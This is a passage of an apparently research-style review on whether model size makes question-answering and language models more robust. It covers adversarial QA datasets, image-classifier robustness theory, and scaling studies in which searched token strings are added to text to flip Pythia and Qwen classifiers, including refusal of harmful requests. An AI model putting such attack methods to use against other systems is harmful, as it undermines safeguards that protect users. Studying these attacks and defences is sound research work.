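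| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD only | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, all data | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

(The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because Bartolo and colleagues accepted only one reference answer per question.)

Adversarial questions make up about a quarter of the full mixture, yet no model lost clean accuracy, not even BiDAF, which is far smaller than the other two. ELECTRA-small had collapsed when the adversarial share rose from 20% to 30%, but its mixture probably contained only a few thousand ordinary examples. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the 10,000 questions written against RoBERTa, it scored 72.1 on SQuAD, compared with 82.8 after training on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages. So even a large encoder lost clean accuracy when adversarial questions replaced ordinary ones, though not when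 they were added to all of SQuAD.

BiDAF learned much less than the transformers. Its score on questions people wrote to fool it rose by 5.7 points, although it had gained 35.6 points from training on AddSent. AddSent's distractors share a pattern that is easy to exploit, and the human questions seem to have no equally simple one. Bartolo and colleagues infer that BiDAF is inherently limited in what it can learn from such questions. Its size may explain that limit, but BiDAF also has an older architecture and lacks the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

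The large encoders' gains carried over well from one set of human questions to another. Adding only the questions written against BiDAF to SQuAD raised RoBERTa's F1 on questions written against RoBERTa from 26.7 to 42.4, while adding the questions collected with RoBERTa itself raised it to 45.9. The weaker model's data thus provided 82% of the gain for RoBERTa, and 80% for BERT. By contrast, BiDAF kept 14% of its gain on AddSentMod, where only the distractor's position and the fake answers had changed. However, the human-written sets share similar passages and instructions, so they are related attacks.

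Some of a question's difficulty is also specific to one set of weights. By design, each original model had an EM of 0 on the questions written against it. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same models on the same SQuAD data with new random seeds, the test scores were 11.6 for BiDAF, 18.9 for BERT and 16.1 for RoBERTa. If a second model does better on examples collected to fool the first, a developer should first check how much better a retrained copy of the first model does.

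### Adversarial and ordinary questions from the same workers

*Beat the AI* compares adversarial questions with SQuAD questions that other people wrote several years earlier. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by assigning workers at random to the two kinds of writing. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another ELECTRA-large, and a third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

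The three groups wrote over 150,000 questions. To keep the datasets comparable, Kaushik and colleagues counted how many of the five adversarial questions on each passage had fooled the model. They put those questions in one dataset, the same number chosen at random from all five in a second, and the same number of ordinary questions in a third. The datasets collected with BERT and their ordinary counterpart had about 11,300 training questions each. The table shows the average EM over ten runs on two tests from other studies.

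| Model | Training questions | Written against RoBERTa | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Fooled BERT | 11.0 | 42.6 |
| | Random adversarial | 12.4 | 51.9 |
| | Ordinary | 9.1 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 60.0 |
| | Random adversarial | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| | Ordinary | 12.8 | 66.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | Fooled BERT | 13.8 | 48.3 |
| | Random adversarial | 14.8 | 55.4 |
| | Ordinary | 11.6 | 58.6 |

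Training on adversarial questions raised scores on the adversarial test but lowered them on SQuAD, which was new to these models, and on most of the twelve outside datasets. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of the twelve, and by more than 10 points of EM on six. On BioASQ, a set of questions about medical articles, BERT scored 35.1 after ordinary questions and 23.5 after questions that had fooled it. The main exception was DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers and whose questions were also written to defeat a model. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after randomly chosen adversarial questions and 24.4 after ordinary ones.

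The kinds of question workers chose may explain part of this. Those trying to fool a model asked fewer questions about dates, probably because the models were good at them, and those facing BERT wrote more questions requiring numerical reasoning. Training only on questions that had fooled BERT was usually worse than training on a random selection of attempts, apparently because the narrower, harder dataset leaves out too much of what a model needs on other data.

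Mixing in the original 23,100 training questions reduced the disadvantage but did not always remove it. RoBERTa's EM on SQuAD was then 58.2 with the questions that had fooled BERT, 65.3 with random adversarial questions and 66.6 with ordinary ones. (The corresponding ELECTRA scores with the fooling questions match BERT's almost exactly on eleven of the twelve outside datasets, which suggests a copying error.)

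All three encoders have more than 300 million parameters. ELECTRA-large lost 10 points on SQuAD, even though it is about three times the size of the ELECTRA-base that gained on both of its tests. This suggests that extra parameters alone don't prevent adversarial training from lowering scores elsewhere. But this experiment replaced ordinary questions with adversarial ones, whereas the usual method mixes the two, and it included no small encoder, which might have lost more.

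### Synthetic questions and live opponents

Adversarial questions written by people are expensive, so *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a way to generate more adversarial questions automatically. One model picks possible answers from the SQuAD training passages, and BART, a text-generating transformer trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the AdversarialQA training set, writes a question for each. Six question-answering models then answer each question. The method keeps the question if at least five give the intended answer, relabels it if at least two agree on a different answer, and discards it if no two agree.

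RoBERTa-large trained first on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Its F1 on the questions written against RoBERTa reached 58.0, compared with 53.1 without the synthetic questions and 26.4 after training on SQuAD alone.

The study also tested the models on questions that crowdworkers asked live. Each worker was randomly assigned to one model and received a bonus for every valid question that model got wrong.

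| Training of RoBERTa-large | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | Questions that fooled it in live trials |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same with synthetic questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |

Gains in F1 on the fixed test did not match gains in the live trial. Training on AdversarialQA doubled F1 but made the model only slightly harder to fool, while adding the synthetic questions raised F1 by just 4.9 points and halved the rate at which people fooled the model. Each model faced only 32 to 40 people, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain. Another version, trained with 1.5 million more synthetic questions from other Wikipedia passages, had nearly the same F1, but people fooled it more often, 12.3% of the time.

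Another of the study's checks, closer to a distractor test, adds a random sentence to the passage and counts how often the model's answer changes. The failure rate was 14.9% after training on SQuAD alone, 14.5% with AdversarialQA added, and 6.3% with the synthetic questions added as well. The harder, human-written questions in AdversarialQA barely changed this rate, even though they doubled the score on the test they were written for. A random sentence is a much weaker distraction than one of AddSent's, but the result suggests that a model can get better at hard questions without becoming much more robust to added text.

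In a single training run, the synthetic data also helped ELECTRA-large. Its F1 rose from 58.0 to 61.0 on questions written against RoBERTa and barely changed on SQuAD, from 88.5 to 88.6. Without any synthetic questions, ELECTRA-large already matched the RoBERTa-large that had trained on them. The two encoders are about the same size, so ELECTRA-large's advantage probably comes from its pretraining. That advantage may depend on the fine-tuning data, however, because RoBERTa-large did better than ELECTRA-large in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment.

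### Stress tests without adversarial training

Larger models might also resist unfamiliar attacks without being trained on them. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained transformer, after ordinary training on SQuAD, and compared them with Match-LSTM, one of the systems from 2017. The last column of the table gives EM on a test that swaps two neighboring letters in every word of the passage.

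| Model | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 17.8 |
| BERT-large | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 |
| XLNet-large | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 46.1 |

Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that the transformers do better because of their many parameters and pretraining. The comparison with Match-LSTM cannot separate these two factors. The three transformers are all large versions, so the differences among them must come from something other than size. RoBERTa extended BERT's pretraining and improved its settings. It scores 5.6 points higher than BERT on AddSent, but also 3.3 points higher on ordinary passages.

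(These AddSent scores follow the worst-case rule, so they are not comparable with the ELECTRA scores.)

Resistance to one attack was also a poor predictor of resistance to another. BERT kept about two thirds of its score on AddSent but only two fifths when every word had swapped letters. AddAny, a 2017 attack that searches for a string of words to mislead a particular model, had reduced the F1 of single BiDAF and Match-LSTM models to below 8. When Aspillaga and colleagues tested the transformers on the strings found for those older models, the transformers lost only 7.5% to 13.5% of their EM. This does not show that they would resist strings designed for them. Jia and Liang had already found that strings designed for one older model were less effective against another, with BiDAF still scoring 57.1 on strings built to defeat Match-LSTM.

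### Size, pretraining and clean accuracy

A better model tends to score higher on almost every test, so a high score under attack may reflect nothing more than general ability. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, used a measure that takes this into account. They first plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on 15 other question-answering datasets and fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this trend:

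effective robustness = F1 on other datasets − F1 expected from its SQuAD score

For instance, if fine-tuned models that score 85 F1 on SQuAD typically average 55 elsewhere, a model that scores 85 on SQuAD and 58 elsewhere has an effective robustness of 3. A model that scores 90 on SQuAD and 60 elsewhere does better on both, but its effective robustness is zero if the trend predicts 60.

The survey covers more than 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. To examine the effect of size, Awadalla and colleagues compared different sizes of BERT, and separately different sizes of GPT-2, so that the architecture and pretraining text stayed the same within each comparison. Effective robustness did not correlate strongly with the number of parameters. Larger models generally did better on the other datasets, but only by about as much as their SQuAD scores would predict.

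How a model learned the task made more difference. Models that answered from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, were more robust than the trend. When GPT models were fine-tuned on small samples, their effective robustness fell as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024, even though their SQuAD scores improved. Two fine-tuning methods designed for robustness, RXF and FreeLB, brought no noticeable gain. FreeLB is a form of gradient-based adversarial training, so its result agrees with what Yang and colleagues found on AddSent.

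One hint that size might matter came from two GPT models with over a billion parameters, which were more robust than smaller ones after fine-tuning on a few examples. But Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible.

The survey's 15 datasets contain news articles, product reviews, exam texts and other material that nobody altered to mislead a model, so it covers only natural changes in the data. Model size could still matter more for distractors. Before adversarial training, ELECTRA-base's lead over ELECTRA-small was about twice as large on AddSent as on SQuAD, but a comparison of only two encoders can't show how much of the AddSent lead goes beyond what ELECTRA-base's better SQuAD score would predict.

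None of the studies described here trains encoders of several sizes on distractors and then tests them on attacks absent from the training data. Anyone who has the trained ELECTRA-small and ELECTRA-base could run a first test with little extra work by moving AddSent's distractors to the front of each passage, replacing the fake answers, and calculating what share of each encoder's AddSent gain carries over. If both keep about 14%, as BiDAF did, ELECTRA-base's larger gain came mostly from learning the shortcut better. A much higher share for ELECTRA-base would be the first sign that a wider encoder learns something more general from the same distractors. Repeating the test after training on AddSentDiverse would show whether ELECTRA-small can also learn it from more varied examples.

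## Theory and image experiments on the capacity robustness needs

The claim that robustness takes a larger network comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes pixel changes too small for people to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, and several later theorems support this finding. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh give a similar explanation for ELECTRA-small's losses. The image research supports their explanation only if distractor sentences make similar demands on a network.

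### Training against the worst small change

Gradient-based adversarial training minimizes the loss under the worst permitted change to each input. Mądry and colleagues treat this as a min-max problem, in which the attack looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss and training looks for the weights θ that minimize that maximum. If the loss stays small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

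Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π pulls any pixel past the limit back to it. Training on CIFAR10 used seven steps of size 2. FGSM, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step as large as the limit allows.

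They also explain why this should take a larger network. A straight line may be enough to separate points of two classes on a sheet of paper. But if an attacker can move each point anywhere within a square around it, the line may cut through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids them all then has to bend, and a network needs more capacity to represent the bends.

### Small image classifiers under strong attacks

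For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 units in the next layer. They then doubled these numbers repeatedly, up to 32, 64 and 1,024. When trained against PGD, the small networks gave the same answer for every image, though ordinary training would have made them accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read from the published curve that accuracy under attack jumps from about 10%, chance level for ten digits, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters. It reaches about 95% at 3 million. The largest network's clean accuracy was only slightly lower after adversarial training, at 98.8% compared with 99.2% after ordinary training.

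The CIFAR10 experiment is closer to the comparison of the two ELECTRA encoders, because it sets one network against a version with layers ten times as wide. Mądry and colleagues report these accuracies in percent, along with the final loss on the examples used in training:

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM attack | PGD attack | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 0.00357 |
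| | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0.00371 |
| Against FGSM | Simple | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0115 |
| | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.00557 |
| Against PGD | Simple | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 1.11 |
| | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 0.0218 |

Training against PGD lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple network and 7.9 in the wide one. Width therefore reduced the robustness-accuracy trade-off but did not remove it. The extra width also raised accuracy much more on clean images (7.9 points) than under the PGD attack (2.1 points). Similarly, in the ELECTRA comparison, adversarial training widened the gap between the encoders far more on SQuAD than on AddSent.

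The training losses are the best evidence for a shortage of capacity. The simple network's loss stayed at 1.11 when it was trained against PGD, about fifty times the wide network's, so it had not fitted its training data. It might have lacked the capacity to express a good solution, or training might have failed to find one. No training losses have been published for ELECTRA-small, so it is unknown whether it also failed to fit its training data.

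Training against FGSM looks more like training on distractors. FGSM produces a narrow range of attacks, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks overfit to them. Both the simple and the wide network scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, just as ELECTRA-small scored higher on AddSent than on SQuAD at the 80-20 ratio. The wide network learned FGSM better than the simple one, but both failed on every image from the stronger PGD attack.

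### Bubeck and Sellke's law

A model can fit n data points with about n parameters, much as one can solve n equations with n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, fitting the points smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the change in the input that caused it. A model with a small Lipschitz constant is robust in the sense that small changes to the input have small effects on the output.

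Let p be the number of parameters, σ² the noise in the labels, and γ the margin by which the model's training error falls below the noise. The law states that, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms,

if (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ, then Lip(f) ≥ (γ/σ) √(nd/p)

With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a model with 10,000 parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must be on the order of 10. To lower the constant to about 1, the model needs about a million parameters.

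The law has three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them stays close to its average almost everywhere. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow.

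The core of the proof is short. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, and give the points random labels of +1 and −1. Because of isoperimetry, the function cannot equal +1 on a large share of the inputs and −1 on another large share. One of the two shares has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Among M such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most

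M · exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log M is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms, so p must be at least about nd/L². L must therefore be at least about √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible, because a model with n(d + 1) parameters can store every point and its label and put a small smooth bump at each point.

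Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST curve, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". MNIST has 60,000 training images, and they put its effective dimension somewhere between 15 and 150, far below the 784 pixels of an image. By the law, a robust network would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, while the networks in the experiment became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had.

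The law does not rule out robust small models. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise might avoid the law's conclusion. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions about n parameters may be enough, which would remove the factor d.

Another difficulty is that the law concerns training error and smoothness, whereas experiments measure accuracy on new images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are related. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by deriving a smoothness bound from the gap between training and test loss under attack. For general distributions, the bound is on the order of n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters and is close to 1 in high dimensions.

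### Fitting attacked examples and classifying new ones

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that achieving low robust training error and low robust test error requires networks of very different sizes. They study ReLU networks that sort inputs into two separated classes, where the attacker can move a point by less than half of the guaranteed margin around it. Up to logarithmic factors, about Nd parameters are enough to classify N training points of dimension d correctly under every permitted attack. At least √(Nd) are necessary in the worst case.

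Keeping error low on new points under attack can require a far larger network. Li and colleagues prove that for some distributions, the network's size must grow exponentially with the input dimension d, however small the attack is. This holds even if a straight boundary separates the classes, which makes ordinary classification easy. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension k, the required size grows exponentially with k instead. They conjecture that real networks have poor robustness on new images because their expressive power is limited, and that better training algorithms would not fix this.

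The CIFAR10 results fit the distinction, since the wide network's training loss was fifty times lower but its test accuracy under attack was only 2.1 points higher. They don't show that expressive power was the obstacle. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even in a simple model of the data, robust learning can take far more examples than ordinary learning. By that explanation, the wide network needed more images. The exponential bound also describes worst-case distributions, and real photographs may be much easier to classify robustly.

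The number of parameters a network needs for a robust fit depends on the strength of the attack. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) defines ρ as the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between training points with different labels. When ρ is very small, a ReLU network needs no more parameters for a robust fit than for an ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors. As ρ grows, the robust fit requires more parameters.

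They also prove that, for some datasets, the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units. With 1,000 input dimensions (d), at least 1,001 training points (N) and ρ = 0.5, that is 250 units. The two ELECTRA encoders differ in width, and the theorem shows that width alone can limit robustness. It doesn't give a minimum width for ELECTRA, though, because an encoder has a different architecture.

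### Scaling laws for robust image classifiers

On CIFAR10, the best accuracy under attack rose from about 44% in the 2017 experiments to 71% by 2023, mostly with very large models. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that more compute improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made the more detailed study. They trained eight networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss to a formula. For images as good as real ones it reads

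L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. More data cannot reduce the first term, so a small model has a floor of its own, A/Nᵅ + E. Above that floor, data can make up for size.

Under the formula, model size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate when more compute is available. By that standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under attack, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.59%. They estimate that halving a model's ideal size raises the compute needed for the same loss by only about 10%. Since compute is proportional to model size times the number of training images, the smaller model needs about 2.2 times as many images.

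This is relevant to ELECTRA-small, whose worst results probably came from the smallest training sets. If distractors behaved like pixel attacks, a smaller encoder would need more examples to match a larger one, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh would have had to train it on more data before concluding that it was too small. However, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that for one family of networks with guaranteed smoothness, the benefit of extra data eventually fades unless the model grows too.

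The best network in the 2024 study reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. It was still first in the CIFAR10 rankings listed in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The scaling law predicts a plateau near 90%, partly because the attack sometimes changes an image so much that its label no longer fits. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network, and 727 of them no longer fit their labels. Corrected AddSent distractors rarely have this problem.

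*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests many vision models against cruder attacks, including random noise, shapes that cover part of the image and other corruptions. The average success rate of these attacks fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This may be the most relevant of the image results because these attacks, like distractors, are not tuned to a particular model. But the larger models also differed in architecture and training data, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to size.

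### From pixels to added sentences

None of these theorems applies directly to AddSent. Gradient-based training searches for the worst of infinitely many changes at every step, whereas training on distractors minimizes an ordinary average over a fixed list:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ with sentence sᵢ added, yᵢ)

Training on a fixed list of sentences has no inner maximum, so each altered passage is one more example to fit. The 2,495 adversarial examples therefore add 2,495 conditions to the 10,570 from the ordinary ones. The factor d in Bubeck and Sellke's law comes from requiring smoothness in all d directions around every point, which this training does not require.

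Smoothness may be the wrong goal, since Jia and Liang blamed the failures on overstability, meaning that models respond too little to changes that alter a sentence's meaning. In the Tesla passage, a model has to treat "Tesla" and "Tadakatsu" very differently although the sentences around them are nearly the same. Training it to respond less to small changes in its input could make this harder. A distractor also adds a whole sentence, so the altered passage lies well outside any small radius around the original.

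Suppose one applies the law anyway and takes the word vectors as inputs. With 384 tokens, ELECTRA-small has 384 × 128 = 49,152 input numbers and ELECTRA-base 384 × 768 = 294,912. For 13,065 training examples, √(nd/p) is

√(13,065 × 49,152 / 14,000,000) = 6.8 for ELECTRA-small

√(13,065 × 294,912 / 110,000,000) = 5.9 for ELECTRA-base

The values are close because the larger encoder also has longer word vectors, which increases d along with p. If the effective dimension were the same for both encoders, the small one's value would be 2.8 times the larger one's. Nobody has measured the effective dimension of SQuAD passages or shown that text satisfies isoperimetry, so the law does not predict how much the two encoders should differ.

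Experiments on text give little support for extending these findings to language models either. The closest match to the theory is Yang and colleagues' gradient-based adversarial training of BERT, in which the smaller encoder gained more clean accuracy than the larger one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that attacks using added sentences succeeded more often as reward models, which score language models' answers, grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters. As far as is known, these reward models had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't show how well they would have learned from it.

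### How much storage the answers need

Whether ELECTRA-small has room for its training examples is easier to estimate. Suppose it learned nothing general and simply memorized every answer. In a window of 384 tokens there are 384 possible starts and 384 possible ends, so an answer takes at most

log₂(384 × 384) = 17.2 bits

The passages and questions need no storage, because the encoder receives them as input. For the 13,065 examples in the 80-20 mixture with the new attacks, the total is

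13,065 × 17.2 = about 0.22 million bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models. At these rates, 14 million parameters could hold 28 to 50 million bits, and the answers would take up less than 1% of that. Even the answers to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions total only 1.5 million bits.

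The rates are rough guides for ELECTRA-small because they come from text-generating models trained from scratch to measure memory. ELECTRA-small is an encoder whose weights already hold what it learned in pretraining, and it had only three passes over the data to change them. But the margin is wide enough to allow for a large error. Storing every answer takes 0.016 bits per parameter, so at the lower rate the answers would fit even if pretraining had used 99% of the storage.

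In theory, far fewer parameters would be enough. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that a ReLU network can memorize N points with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. But each weight would need many digits of precision, and ordinary training is unlikely to find such weights.

Limited storage is therefore unlikely to explain ELECTRA-small's losses. Whether the model has enough expressive power is harder to judge. Chen and Tanrikulu's inoculated encoder shows that a network of this width can do fairly well on both SQuAD and AddOneSent. It is unknown whether such a network can also keep the full clean score and resist unfamiliar attacks, or whether training would find the weights to do so.

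### A theorem about examples in the prompt

A more recent theorem does concern transformers, but in the setting of in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) derive a bound under which larger models can withstand larger shifts in the tasks they are given.

They analyze a transformer with a single layer of simplified, linear attention. Each task is to predict numbers from a linear rule in d dimensions, given N examples. The adversary may change the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ. If m is the dimension of an attention head, the worst-case error is at most

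ordinary error + C₁ ρ √(d/m) + C₂ ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

For a fixed tolerance, the largest safe ρ then grows at least in proportion to √m, so a model would need heads four times as large to withstand a shift twice as large.

Zhang and colleagues checked the derivation with the proof assistant Lean, so the bound follows from its assumptions. But the dependence on m is one of those assumptions. The proof needs a limit on how strongly a change of task affects the loss, and it assumes that this limit shrinks as √(d/m) "under the linear multi-head scaling assumptions". The lemma it cites for the limit does not contain m.

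According to another lemma in the paper, the trained model makes exactly the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula does not contain the head dimension m. Two models with different head dimensions that both satisfied the lemma would therefore give identical answers and be equally robust, which makes the bound's dependence on m hard to believe. The bound may be correct as an upper limit, but it doesn't establish that the smaller model is less robust.

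In simulations the safe ρ grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained language models by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. These are the results for one family, Qwen2.5-Instruct, on a task of sorting texts into safe and unsafe:

| Parameters | Head dimension | Layers | Clean accuracy, 8 examples | Safe share, 4 examples | Safe share, 8 examples |
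|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The first three Qwen models become more robust with size, as predicted, but the 7-billion-parameter model does worse than the 3-billion one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its having fewer layers. Depth doesn't explain the results for the Cerebras-GPT family, where a 12-layer model with 590 million parameters tolerated 30% flipped labels and a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion tolerated only 20%. Head dimension also explains little. Doubling it should multiply the safe share by 1.41, but when it doubled between the first and second Qwen models, the share rose by a factor of only 1.08 with four examples and 1.16 with eight. The share rose more between the second and third models,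 which have the same head dimension.

They also report that the safe share grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.276, with an R² of 0.999 for the first three models and four examples. But the values in the table give a power of about 0.25 and an R² of 0.77.

The theorem is also about models that learn from the labels in their prompts, and the test can reward models that ignore them. When half the labels are wrong, the examples no longer show which label is which. A model that still exceeds 70% with 60% of labels flipped must be relying on what it already knew about safe and unsafe texts, so its robustness comes from ignoring the labels.

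Clean accuracy and the safe share had a correlation of 0.90 across all 21 models. Similarly, Awadalla and colleagues found that larger question-answering models did better on unfamiliar datasets mostly because they were better at the task.

The theorem would not explain the ELECTRA results even if it covered fine-tuned encoders. The small and base encoders both have 12 layers and a head dimension of 64 (256/4 and 768/12), so they have the same capacity by Zhang and colleagues' measure.

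## Model size and robustness in larger language models

Two encoders are too few to show how much robustness varies for reasons other than size. If it varies a lot, results from a third or fourth size could contradict the trend between the first two. The largest study across many model sizes comes from the research organization FAR AI. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, July 2024) reported that larger language models respond better to adversarial training but gain little robustness from size alone. The latest version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), adds models, tasks and attacks and reverses one of the early findings.

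### Ten sizes of the same model

Most of the results come from Pythia, a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text with the same procedure, so comparing them separates the effect of size from that of pretraining data. Comparing the two ELECTRA encoders does not. Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer, which left them with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Two of the classifiers, with 17.6 million and 123.7 million parameters, are close in size to ELECTRA-small and ELECTRA-base.

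They repeated many of the tests on Qwen2.5, a newer family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effect of size is harder to isolate in this family because its pretraining data is not public, and they estimate that the smallest model was trained on more text than the others.

The six main tasks each have two possible answers. The model decides, for example, whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two conversations with an assistant is more harmless, or which of two words is longer. None involves marking an answer in a passage. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98.0% of emails correctly, compared with 99.0% for the largest, so a difference in robustness on spam is unlikely to reflect a difference in ordinary ability.

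The attacks search for a short string of tokens that makes the model change its answer when added to the text, normally at the end. One attack tries strings at random, and two search more systematically. As with AddSent, the correct answer stays the same, but the strings are mostly gibberish rather than normal English like AddSent's distractor sentences.

The attack success rate counts only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, a filter that AddSent EM lacks.

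### Size without adversarial training

After ordinary fine-tuning, larger models were often but not always more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was comparing word lengths. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

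In the first version of their paper, Howe and colleagues looked for the source of this unevenness by fine-tuning the same Pythia models with different random seeds and from slightly earlier points in pretraining. Robustness varied across these runs at least as much as it did across a tenfold difference in size. ELECTRA-base is only eight times as large as ELECTRA-small, so part of its lead on AddSent before adversarial training could be due to chance, and another pair of the same sizes might show a different lead.

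The exception was a seventh task, in which Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests. Robustness on this task rose steadily with size. The versions tested had already undergone safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models had learned more from it.

### Adversarial training at every size

They then trained the Pythia classifiers, and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion parameters, against the attacks. Each round has three steps:

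1. Attack 200 training examples, searching for strings that fool the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, some from this pool and the rest from 20,000 clean ones.
3. Train the model on them, then start the next round with a longer search.

In round r the mixture contains 200 × r attacked examples, up to 800. Attacked examples therefore make up 20% of the mixture in the first round, 40% in the second, and 80% from the fourth onwards. Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, recent ones and those with a high loss are more likely to be drawn. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through five, so that each used a similar amount of compute.

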